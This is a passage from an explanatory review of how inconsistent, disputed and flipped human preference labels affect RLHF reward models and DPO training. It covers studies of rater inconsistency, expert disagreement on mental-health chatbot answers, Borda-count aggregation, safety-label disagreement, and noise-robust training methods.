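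These counts cannot show how common each type is in RLHF data. There are only 44 cases, all of them already inconsistent, which also explains why genuine preferences are so rare among them. The researchers inferred each type from the content and the scores because they could not observe what raters were thinking. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. That result follows largely from their definition of a non-attitude, which was based partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

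Some of these cases may have a more mundane cause in the PRISM interface. From the second turn onwards, both answers came from the same model, which could give the same short answer twice. A rater who saw two identical replies side by side might have scored one and paid little attention to the other. Kirk and colleagues also expected the slider to add some noise within each person's scores, because it demands more thought than a simple choice. A score can also shift without changing the preference label, which is often all that RLHF uses. Someone who scores an answer 87 on one day and 54 on another may still prefer it to the alternative both times.

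### Unsteady raters and lower harm scores

The finding most relevant to safety labels is that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored harm 13.2 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

For this analysis they measured inconsistency in a new way. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the theme labels on which all three agreed. They then calculated a ratio for each rater *a* and theme *t*:

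$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s scores in random groups of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The researchers interpret a lower ratio as a sign of steadier preferences.

They next simulated panels of five raters, a size closer to ordinary labelling than PluriHarms's hundred, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Their main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix supports only 11.3%. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts. Panels of inconsistent raters did so on another 11, and the 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together.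 The paper also describes filtering as shifting the average score by 13 points, but that is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Even with the smaller effects, a safety filter trained on everyone's scores would let through some prompts that the steadier raters consider harmful. A developer could not easily screen out unsteady raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or nothing about which raters were unsteady.

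The ratio may not measure self-contradiction, however. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious requests on the same theme. A careful rater who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 80 has widely spread scores within that theme, so her ratio could be close to 1. Another rater who gives 90 to everything about privacy and 30 to everything about the workplace has a ratio near zero, although he ignores what each prompt asks for. Strict raters whose scores on serious themes cluster near 100 would also tend to look consistent, which could produce part of the correlation with harm scores.

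No expert judged which half was right, either. For a question about finding weaknesses in an app, a lenient label might help an intruder, while a strict one might stop a programmer from testing her own product. The halves could differ because people in one of them made the same mistake, or because the two groups hold different values.

### Noise models, attention checks and repeat labels

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that developers need only use existing statistical models for noisy labels, such as versions of Bradley-Terry that estimate each rater's reliability. They reply that the four types require different treatment. A model that gives an unreliable rater less weight cannot distinguish an answer that contained no preference from one whose preference depended on the wording. They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors are biased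 in one direction.

The first part of this reply is stronger than the second. A model with a separate strictness setting for each rater could account for a 13-point difference between lenient and strict people. But it could not determine from the scores alone which level of strictness was correct, or detect a wording effect that most raters shared. Methods for correcting noisy labels also depend on assumptions about the noise, which other researchers have tested by deliberately flipping labels.

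Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items still contradicted themselves, and that inconsistency varied with wording and content. They do not report a separate rate of contradiction for those raters. The median PluriHarms participant took 65 minutes to answer 60 survey questions and rate 150 prompts, which leaves at most about 25 seconds for each prompt. Haste could explain a good deal of the inconsistency, and wording may also affect tired or hurried people most.

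The PluriHarms ratings seem to carry some stable information about individual raters, though part of it may only be how strictly each person uses the scale. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict individual raters' scores on new prompts. It was off by about 20 points on average when given examples of the rater's own earlier scores, and by about 25 when given the group's average scores instead. Work such as *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses PRISM to adapt models to individual users, makes sense only to the extent that those users have steady preferences.

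Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters would produce a better one. They also accept that PRISM and PluriHarms may be unrepresentative. Both datasets focus on contested subjects, where unstable judgments are most likely, while a company's production labels include many pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The researchers chose these two because more widely used datasets rarely record the same person judging the same output twice.

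Collecting such repeats would cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their earlier answers. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job at 50 cents a label adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure". A security team that labels its own test results could use the same check. It would catch a reviewer who switches between preferring parameterised queries and the home-made filter, but not one who consistently prefers the filter.

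## Three psychiatrists who could not agree on safe answers

When ordinary raters don't know enough to judge an answer, one remedy is to hire experts, but experts may also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers to people in distress, where a bad answer can lead to a death. They agreed so little that the researchers doubt whether an average of their scores is a valid label.

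### How the psychiatrists rated the answers

The researchers invented messages from people with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts and hallucinations to drinking and ADHD. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the writer described them. In one message the writer hints that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate"; in a blunter version, the writer admits to heavy drinking. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages.

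The psychiatrists had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then rated all 360 answers alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. A rubric described every level. This produced 1,080 sets of ratings, one from each psychiatrist for each answer.

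Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly by the intraclass correlation (ICC). Under a common guideline, any ICC below 0.40 is poor, and the ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores was below that on every factor.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Gap between highest and lowest psychiatrist's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 1.69 points |
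| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 0.82 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 1.24 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 0.73 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 0.40 |

Averaging over more experts would raise the ICC further. By the standard formula, using nine psychiatrists like these three would raise it for all factors together from 0.269 to about 0.77, which the same guideline calls excellent. Another panel of nine with a similar mix of opinions would produce much the same averages, but the ICC would not show whether that mix was the right one.

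The boundaries factor covers whether an answer makes clear what a chatbot cannot do and when to see a professional. Its alpha of −0.203 means that the psychiatrists' scores for the same answer differed more than scores picked at random from all the answers. This happens when raters use different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, their scores would never match, while two scores picked at random would match about half the time, so alpha would be close to −1. With three raters, alpha cannot fall much below −0.5.

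Jafari and colleagues read the negative value as a sign that one psychiatrist scored high where the others scored low. The positive ICC on the same factor suggests a milder disagreement, in which the psychiatrists ranked the answers in weakly similar ways but scored them at very different levels. One of them, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers and averaged 2.13, while Expert A averaged 3.82.

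The researchers also report that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, but by their figures it was about as high on hallucinations. Scores lay on average 0.602 points from their mean for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but is about a seventh of a point. The most disputed individual answers support the researchers' claim better, since seven of the top ten, including the first six, concerned suicide or self-harm.

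### Three standards for a good answer

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A looked first for possible harm, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm even if they offered little therapeutic help. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the person would close the chat. Expert C wanted answers to allow for the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or what care they can get, C gave high marks for boundaries only to answers that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

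A gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of those same answers a 2. Those scores average 3, which the rubric describes as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still mildly over-directive. Neither psychiatrist had described the answers that way. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaged labels "arithmetic compromises". A model trained on them learns a standard that nobody chose and no expert on the panel holds.

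They argue that longer calibration would not have helped, because one expert would have had to give up a defensible standard, and experts who talk until they agree may be conforming to the group. The interviews support their central point, since A and C clearly disagreed about what a chatbot should do for its users. But the rubric may have widened the gap in scores. A 4 required an answer to state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care where warranted, while a 2 described an answer that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither level. Separate scores for the disclaimer and the referral might have brought the two experts much closer, with only the need for a disclaimer still in dispute.

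The researchers' account of Expert C is also flawed. They say C saw the answers as both the most harmful and the least adequate, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But 5 is the safest score on both factors in their rubric, so C judged the answers safer than the other two experts did, including the safety-minded Expert A. This makes it hard to explain all of C's scores by a single strict outlook.

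An ICC can be low even when disagreements are small. This happens when the answers are all about equally good, because little of the variation in scores can then come from real differences between them. On both harm factors, every psychiatrist's average was 3.9 or higher, and scores typically lay about half a point from their mean.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it cannot separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every answer once, so some of the disagreement may come from raters contradicting themselves, as they did in PRISM and PluriHarms. They also judged single replies to invented messages, without a patient's history. Psychiatrists disagree even when they have met the patient. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78,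 depending on the diagnosis. They call their own result an existence proof and ask for replications with other panels.

Expert B told the interviewer, "There's no blood test for a good response." The result may not carry over to fields where experts can check an answer. For example, engineers who disagree about a home-made filter can attack it and see whether it holds.

### How pooled preferences can overrule the majority

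RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which removes part of the problem. If Expert C scores every answer lower than Expert A does by the same amount, that difference disappears when each picks the better of two answers. Disagreement about which answer is better remains, and the reward model has to turn it into one score per answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was. They proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, after a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives:

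$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

*p(a,b)* is the share of raters who prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, with *p(a,a)* set to one half, and |𝒜| is the number of answers.

Suppose the student's question about the flaw in an old home router has three possible answers: a full explanation, an outline of the flaw with instructions for the update, and a bare link to the update. Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% think a full explanation is dangerous, so they rank the outline first, the link second and the full explanation last.

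| Answer | Preferred to the full explanation | Preferred to the outline | Preferred to the link | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Outline | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Link | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The outline gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the full explanation to it. Every rater prefers the outline to the link, which raises the outline's score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares scores the outline about 0.3 above the full explanation, so it predicts that only 42% of raters prefer the full explanation. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, the trained policy gives the outline about 95% of the time.

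The full explanation would have won if the link had not been among the options. The developer, who chose which answers to show, therefore changed the outcome by including an answer that nobody ranked first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, the majority could get its way by pretending to prefer the link to the outline.

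The outline may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick the head-to-head winner as a known weakness of Borda counting. But a rule that always picked that winner would give the full explanation to everyone, including the people who consider it dangerous. Both rules are defensible, but a developer who pools the labels adopts the Borda rule without having considered the other.

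Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns not to mention it. This saves most users a little reading time, but poorer students may lose information they need to afford college. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal this difference in stakes. Suppose half the users gain three units of benefit from an answer and half lose one, or that half gain one and half lose three. The labels split evenly in both cases, but the answer helps on average in the first and does harm on average in the second.

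The researchers show that the pooled order matches the order of average benefit when disagreement behaves like the same random noise around every answer. Their Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model free to assign any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds Dai and Fleisig's caveat that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of related answers and changes as the developer collects labels. For a real system, the Borda count can therefore indicate the kind of distortion to expect but can't predict it precisely.

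### Safety labels from larger groups

Larger groups of raters also disagree about safety. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After they removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

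The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. A majority vote among 104 raters cancels nearly all random mistakes, so most of the gap probably comes from something that many raters shared. They may have missed dangers that the expert recognised or held a looser standard, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, which cover matters such as endorsing brands, so a conversation can break a rule without endangering anyone. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error.

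*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* also compares more than 100 crowd raters with safety experts on 350 conversations. It traces patterns of disagreement to the structure and content of the dialogue and to raters' reasons, and recommends against treating the expert label as correct by default. At NeurIPS 2024, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant reported in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that safety labels from demographically diverse raters contradicted one another and that existing methods of combining the labels did not remove the contradictions. Those methods also erased differences that appear only when several traits, such as age and ethnicity, are considered together.

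*Hidden Consensus* examines whether a question has only one acceptable answer. Malaysia's independence, for example, can mean that of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. For each of 107 prompts drawn from local online discussions, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers each won a majority, so picking a single winner would discard at least one answer that most judges had accepted.

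That figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural outlooks than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The case for coherent outlooks therefore depends on the reasons participants wrote down. The researchers did not train a reward model. A real one would also give the runner-up a score, so the policy would drop that answer only if the KL penalty were weak. The exercise does establish that people often accept several answers, which a forced choice between two cannot record.

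### Alternatives to a single reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional rewards, in which a reward model gives each answer a spread of possible scores. The spread is wide when raters are likely to disagree about the answer. They tested the model on Anthropic's comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts usually showed which standard applied, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then checked how the reward models scored answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

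An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreaks. One version of the distributional model did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers ranked answers by average score. A more cautious rule, which ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's spread of scores, cut the same model's rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The artificial relabelling made the conflict between standards sharper than in the original data, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

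Somebody has to decide how cautious the rule should be. Ranking answers by the low end of their scores penalises any answer that raters dispute, even one that a network's defender needs, such as a full explanation of the router flaw. Like a split vote, the spread of scores doesn't show why raters differ.

A developer could instead train a separate reward for each group of raters, such as those who want explicit disclaimers and those who don't. The developer would then have to decide who forms a group and which group's reward applies to each user. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that grouping people by one trait at a time will miss real differences. In the DICES data, even which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the statistic used. Jafari and colleagues would rather have experts declare their outlook before they start rating, so that each label can be traced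 to a standard. The operator of a crisis line could then favour the outlook that suits its callers, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't know whether the next user will be in crisis or merely curious.

Maximin objectives keep a single policy but train it to serve the worst-served group as well as possible. *Hidden Consensus* cites MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, among the work on group-aware objectives. In its simplest form the goal is

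$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_g(x,y)\,]$$

where *r_g* is the reward learned from group *g*. A group of five raters then has as much protection as a group of five hundred. This helps the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it would equally protect a group whose members all mistakenly prefer the home-made filter. Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards within each group, so the developer must also choose a common scale before anyone can say which group is worst off.

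Jafari and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a signal to hand a conversation to a person or to make the system more conservative. A downstream security team could do this without the developer's labels by having several of its own experts rate a sample of answers and noting the topics they disagree on. The team would still have to decide how much disagreement warrants calling in a person and which standard that person should apply.

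## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

When raters disagree about a chatbot's answer, often nobody can tell which labels are wrong. Researchers therefore start with labels they treat as correct and reverse some of them. Because they know which labels they reversed, they can measure how much harm the wrong labels do and how much of that harm a fix removes.

### Google's experiment of 2024

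In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its preferences as correct. A smaller, 770-million-parameter model generated eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They used the reward model to label the better answer in each pair, then flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels. They trained the smaller model on the resulting data with DPO and used the reward model to measure how often its answers beat those it gave before this training.

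Gao and colleagues tested a realistic range of error rates, citing an estimate that crowd workers' preferences are wrong 19% to 37% of the time on one common test. They tried three kinds of error: random flips, errors that become more likely as the two answers get closer in quality, and random error added to each answer's score.

Until about 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat its starting version more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the model worse. The kind of labeling error made no significant difference.

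The paper's abstract gives only the steepest figure, a 30-point loss for a 10-point increase in noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats this figure without mentioning that it applies only when nearly half the labels are already wrong.

Gao and colleagues also tested some remedies. A stronger KL penalty did not generally help. Discarding close pairs, in which one answer was only slightly better, helped against the two kinds of error that concentrate on such pairs, even when it removed more than half the data. It did not help against random flips, which affect clear and close pairs equally. However, the researchers identified close pairs with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and no real developer has such a model. OpenAI's summarisation team, which could judge closeness only by its raters' confidence, got better results without such filtering.

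The experiment cannot detect mistakes that most of the human raters made, because the reward model learned from their labels and those mistakes became part of the "truth". If most raters had preferred home-made filters to parameterised queries, the final test would have rewarded the small model for recommending filters.

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a share *p* of raters truly prefer answer A, and each label then flips with probability *q*. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label survived, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

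$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = (1-2q)\,p + q$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a simpler form:

$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2q)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Flips therefore pull every preference towards an even split by the same factor. As long as *q* is below one half, the better answer is still preferred more often. *ROPO* (2024) calls this symmetric noise the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. It adds that, for preferences, a flip rate that depends on whether the first or second answer is truly better would be equivalent, because swapping the answers' positions swaps the correct label.

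If 95% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 77% of the labels favour A. The reward model still ranks A higher, but the fitted reward gap shrinks from about 2.9 to 1.2. Suppose a policy is then trained on the fitted rewards with a penalty β of 0.5, starting from a model that gives the two answers equally often. It gives the worse answer about once in 360 replies with clean labels and about once in 12 with flipped labels.

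A developer could use a weaker penalty to compensate, but flips shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a 60% preference keeps about 60% of its reward gap, while a 95% preference keeps 41%. However strongly raters prefer A, no more than 80% of labels can favour it, so the gap never exceeds 1.4. Random flips therefore reduce the gap most when almost all raters agree that an answer is bad.

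With enough labels, a developer who knows the flip rate can solve the equation for *p* and correct for the flips. Flips are a bigger problem in small datasets, where they make a real preference hard to tell from chance. The table shows how many labels it takes to put a true 60% preference two standard errors away from an even split. These labels can be spread across similar pairs, because a reward model pools evidence from them.

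| Labels flipped | A 60% preference appears as | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100 |
| 10% | 58% | 156 |
| 20% | 56% | 278 |
| 30% | 54% | 625 |
| 40% | 52% | 2,500 |
| 45% | 51% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

This pattern probably explains the shape of Gao's results. Raising the noise from 0 to 30% multiplies the number of labels needed by about six, and raising it from 30% to 45% multiplies that number by another 16.

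Later work confirms that moderate random noise does limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on a standard test. The score fell to 0.804 when random labels replaced 25% of the originals, 0.757 at 50%, and 0.532, close to guessing, at 100%. These percentages are not comparable with Gao's, because a random label on a two-way choice matches the original half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels flips only about 25%. Both sets of results conflict with Jafari and colleagues' remark that even low levels of random noise can drastically degrade reward models.

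### Flips that depend on the answers

The reassuring part of this analysis holds only if raters flip fewer than half the labels on every kind of question. Suppose that raters flip 60% of labels on security questions because the worse answers look more thorough. A true preference of 95% for the better answer then appears as 41% in the labels, so the worse answer wins. More labels do not help, because the raters share the same error. If security questions make up 1% of the data and the flip rate elsewhere is 10%, the overall rate is 10.5%, which looks harmless.

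Gao and colleagues' finding that the kind of error hardly matters may not hold for other kinds, because all three they tested left the right answer more likely to win on every pair. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter answers, using Anthropic's comparisons and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. With clean labels, a model trained by DPO ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. Flipping 40% of labels at random reduced this to 57.0%, while flipping only 10% in favour of shorter answers reduced it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Length-based flips can do more damage because a model can learn from them that shorter is better and apply that rule to every pair, which it can't do with random flips.

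Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features such as answer length. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 68.2% to 51.9% on one dataset and from 98.9% to 58.6% on another. On the first dataset, an AI judge still preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's about 64% of the time. A trained model can therefore win most comparisons with its starting model even when it ranks pairs little better than chance.

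Real errors may resemble these flips more than random ones, since the inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms also tended in particular directions.

### A loss that corrects for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the training loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let ε be the flip rate, *L(w, l)* the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, and *L(l, w)* the loss if the label were reversed. The corrected loss is

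$$\hat{L}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the model scores the better answer higher by 1. Its ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if the label has been flipped. With a flip rate of 20%, the average loss is 0.51, so the wrong labels raise the loss even though the model ranked the answers correctly. The corrected loss is −0.02 on a right label and 1.65 on a flipped one. At the same flip rate, it averages 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss on clean data.

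The correction does not identify which labels are flipped. On a flipped pair, it pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than ordinary DPO does, and relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh that push.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the trained model's parameters is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of comparisons. To match the accuracy that DPO achieves with clean data, a developer needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels, the same factor as in the table above. Under further conditions, the bound also limits how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible.

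The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- A single underlying reward generates the true preferences through the Bradley-Terry model.
- Every label flips with the same probability, which is below one half.
- The developer knows that probability.
- The starting model's answers are varied enough to reveal every feature that affects the reward.
- The policy has a simple log-linear form. For neural networks in general, the bound includes an error that more data does not remove.

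The correction worked well where the researchers controlled the flips. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, treated a sentiment classifier's judgments as the truth, and flipped 40% of the preference labels. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected version, which matched training on clean labels. Reinforcement learning scored 0.94 with a corrected reward model and 0.78 with an uncorrected one.

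The true flip rate in Anthropic's dialogue data was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. In GPT-4's evaluations, a Llama 2 model trained with the corrected loss improved its win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. But errors that annotators share appear in both the training and held-out labels, so choosing the rate by held-out accuracy cannot reveal them.

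When Xu and colleagues made flips depend on the answers, the correction became unreliable. With 10% of labels flipped, it was more accurate than ordinary DPO (65.9% against 61.8%), but with 40% flipped, its accuracy fell to 47.7%, worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing. Xu and colleagues' method, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, still scored 70.8%. However, the test favoured their method, because a logistic formula had produced the flips and the method fitted another logistic formula, with answer length as its only input. Their proof that this estimate converges quickly also assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences exactly.

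How well other methods perform also depends on the test. *CompassDPO* (2026) and *PLC-DPO* (2026) each report that their method performs best at every flip rate tested, up to 30%. Cho and colleagues found that a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO when they flipped at least 20% of the labels according to length. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily reversed, did better. But with 20% random flips, a model trained with their method scored 27.8% on a chatbot test, down from 35.7% with clean labels. About 70% of the pairs that the method gave the least weight still had correct labels.

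### Estimating each rater's reliability

If several people label each pair, a developer can try to work out which of them to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented such a method at the machine learning conference ICML. They call it Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), and it adapts a statistical technique from 1979. RGPO assumes that each pair has a true preference, which may be a tie, and describes each rater by a table of probabilities:

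$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = P(\text{rater } j \text{ answers } k \mid \text{the true preference is } t)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the true preference on each pair from the raters' votes and their current tables.
2. Re-estimate each rater's table from how often the rater's votes match those preferences.
3. Repeat both steps until the estimates settle, then remove the pairs judged to be ties.
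4. Train on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

The weighting reduces the influence of disputed pairs only moderately. In the standard setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three training methods. On the MultiPref dataset, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, RGPO raised a DPO-trained Llama 3 model's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% on a chatbot test that corrects for length, and from 43.7% to 46.6% on a harder test. Across the experiments, 32 of 36 results improved and four fell slightly, but only 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 involved SimPO, a variant of DPO that had performed very badly on the second dataset. On that dataset,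 RGPO raised one SimPO-trained model's win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% the model had scored before this training.

These average gains are useful, but the experiments had no known correct preferences to compare against. Automatic evaluators compared the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models, and nobody checked whether RGPO had found the right preference on any pair. Part of the gain may come from discarding disputed pairs, because RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. Removing the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence helped less than RGPO did, which makes it less likely that filtering explains the whole gain, though the two methods removed different pairs.

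A rater can have a low reliability score without being careless. Huang and colleagues found a group of MultiPref raters with very low scores and concluded that most scored low because they had labelled too few items. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated reliability for the same 227 people and also found a low-scoring group, but described its members as noisy annotators whose labels deserved less weight. The second dataset had no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the list as if it were a rater.

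### The limits of correction from labels alone

All these methods have to separate the raters' true preference from the errors in reporting it, and the labels may not contain enough information to do so. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability *w*, the probability that the label reports the true preference. In the notation used above, the probability of a label for A is

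$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \big(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)(2p - 1)$$

The labels depend only on the product of the two brackets. If 77% of labels favour A, the true preference for A could be 77% with no flips, 95% with 20% of labels flipped, or 5% with 80% flipped. In the last case, B is the better answer. More labels would measure the 77% more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

Identifying the raters does not remove this problem. Suppose five people label a set of security questions, with ties not allowed. Three always choose the home-made filter, and the other two, who are experts, always choose parameterised queries. Two explanations fit these labels equally well. Either the filter is always better, the three are perfectly reliable and the experts are always wrong, or the queries are always better, the experts are perfectly reliable and the three are always wrong. If a method like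 RGPO starts from the majority vote, it will settle on the first explanation and give the experts no influence. It will then treat the three-to-two split as unanimous and give the wrong answer the full training weight of 0.88.

In a larger dataset, the experts' scores would rise because they would agree with the others on many ordinary questions. But RGPO gives each person one reliability score for all subjects, so it could not give the experts' votes extra weight on security. Disagreement about values causes a different problem. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer. If psychiatrists had different standards of good care, a low score would mean only that a psychiatrist often disagreed with the others.

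These methods can therefore recover a preference that raters share if their errors follow the assumed pattern. When raters share an error, a developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the errors follow that pattern. The developer could test this by mixing in security questions whose answers engineers have already checked by attacking them. If raters chose the weaker answer on 30 of 50 such questions, the estimated flip rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could still be below one half. With the same rate on 200 questions, the margin would be about 7 points, enough to conclude that raters were wrong more often than right.

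## What happens when a model is optimised against a slightly wrong reward

A reward model would be slightly wrong even if every label were correct, because raters judge only a sample of answers and the model has to score any answer the policy might write. Its errors do little harm as long as it only scores ordinary answers. They matter more once a policy trains against it, because an overrated answer gets the same score as a good one and training favours both.

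### OpenAI's gold-reward experiments

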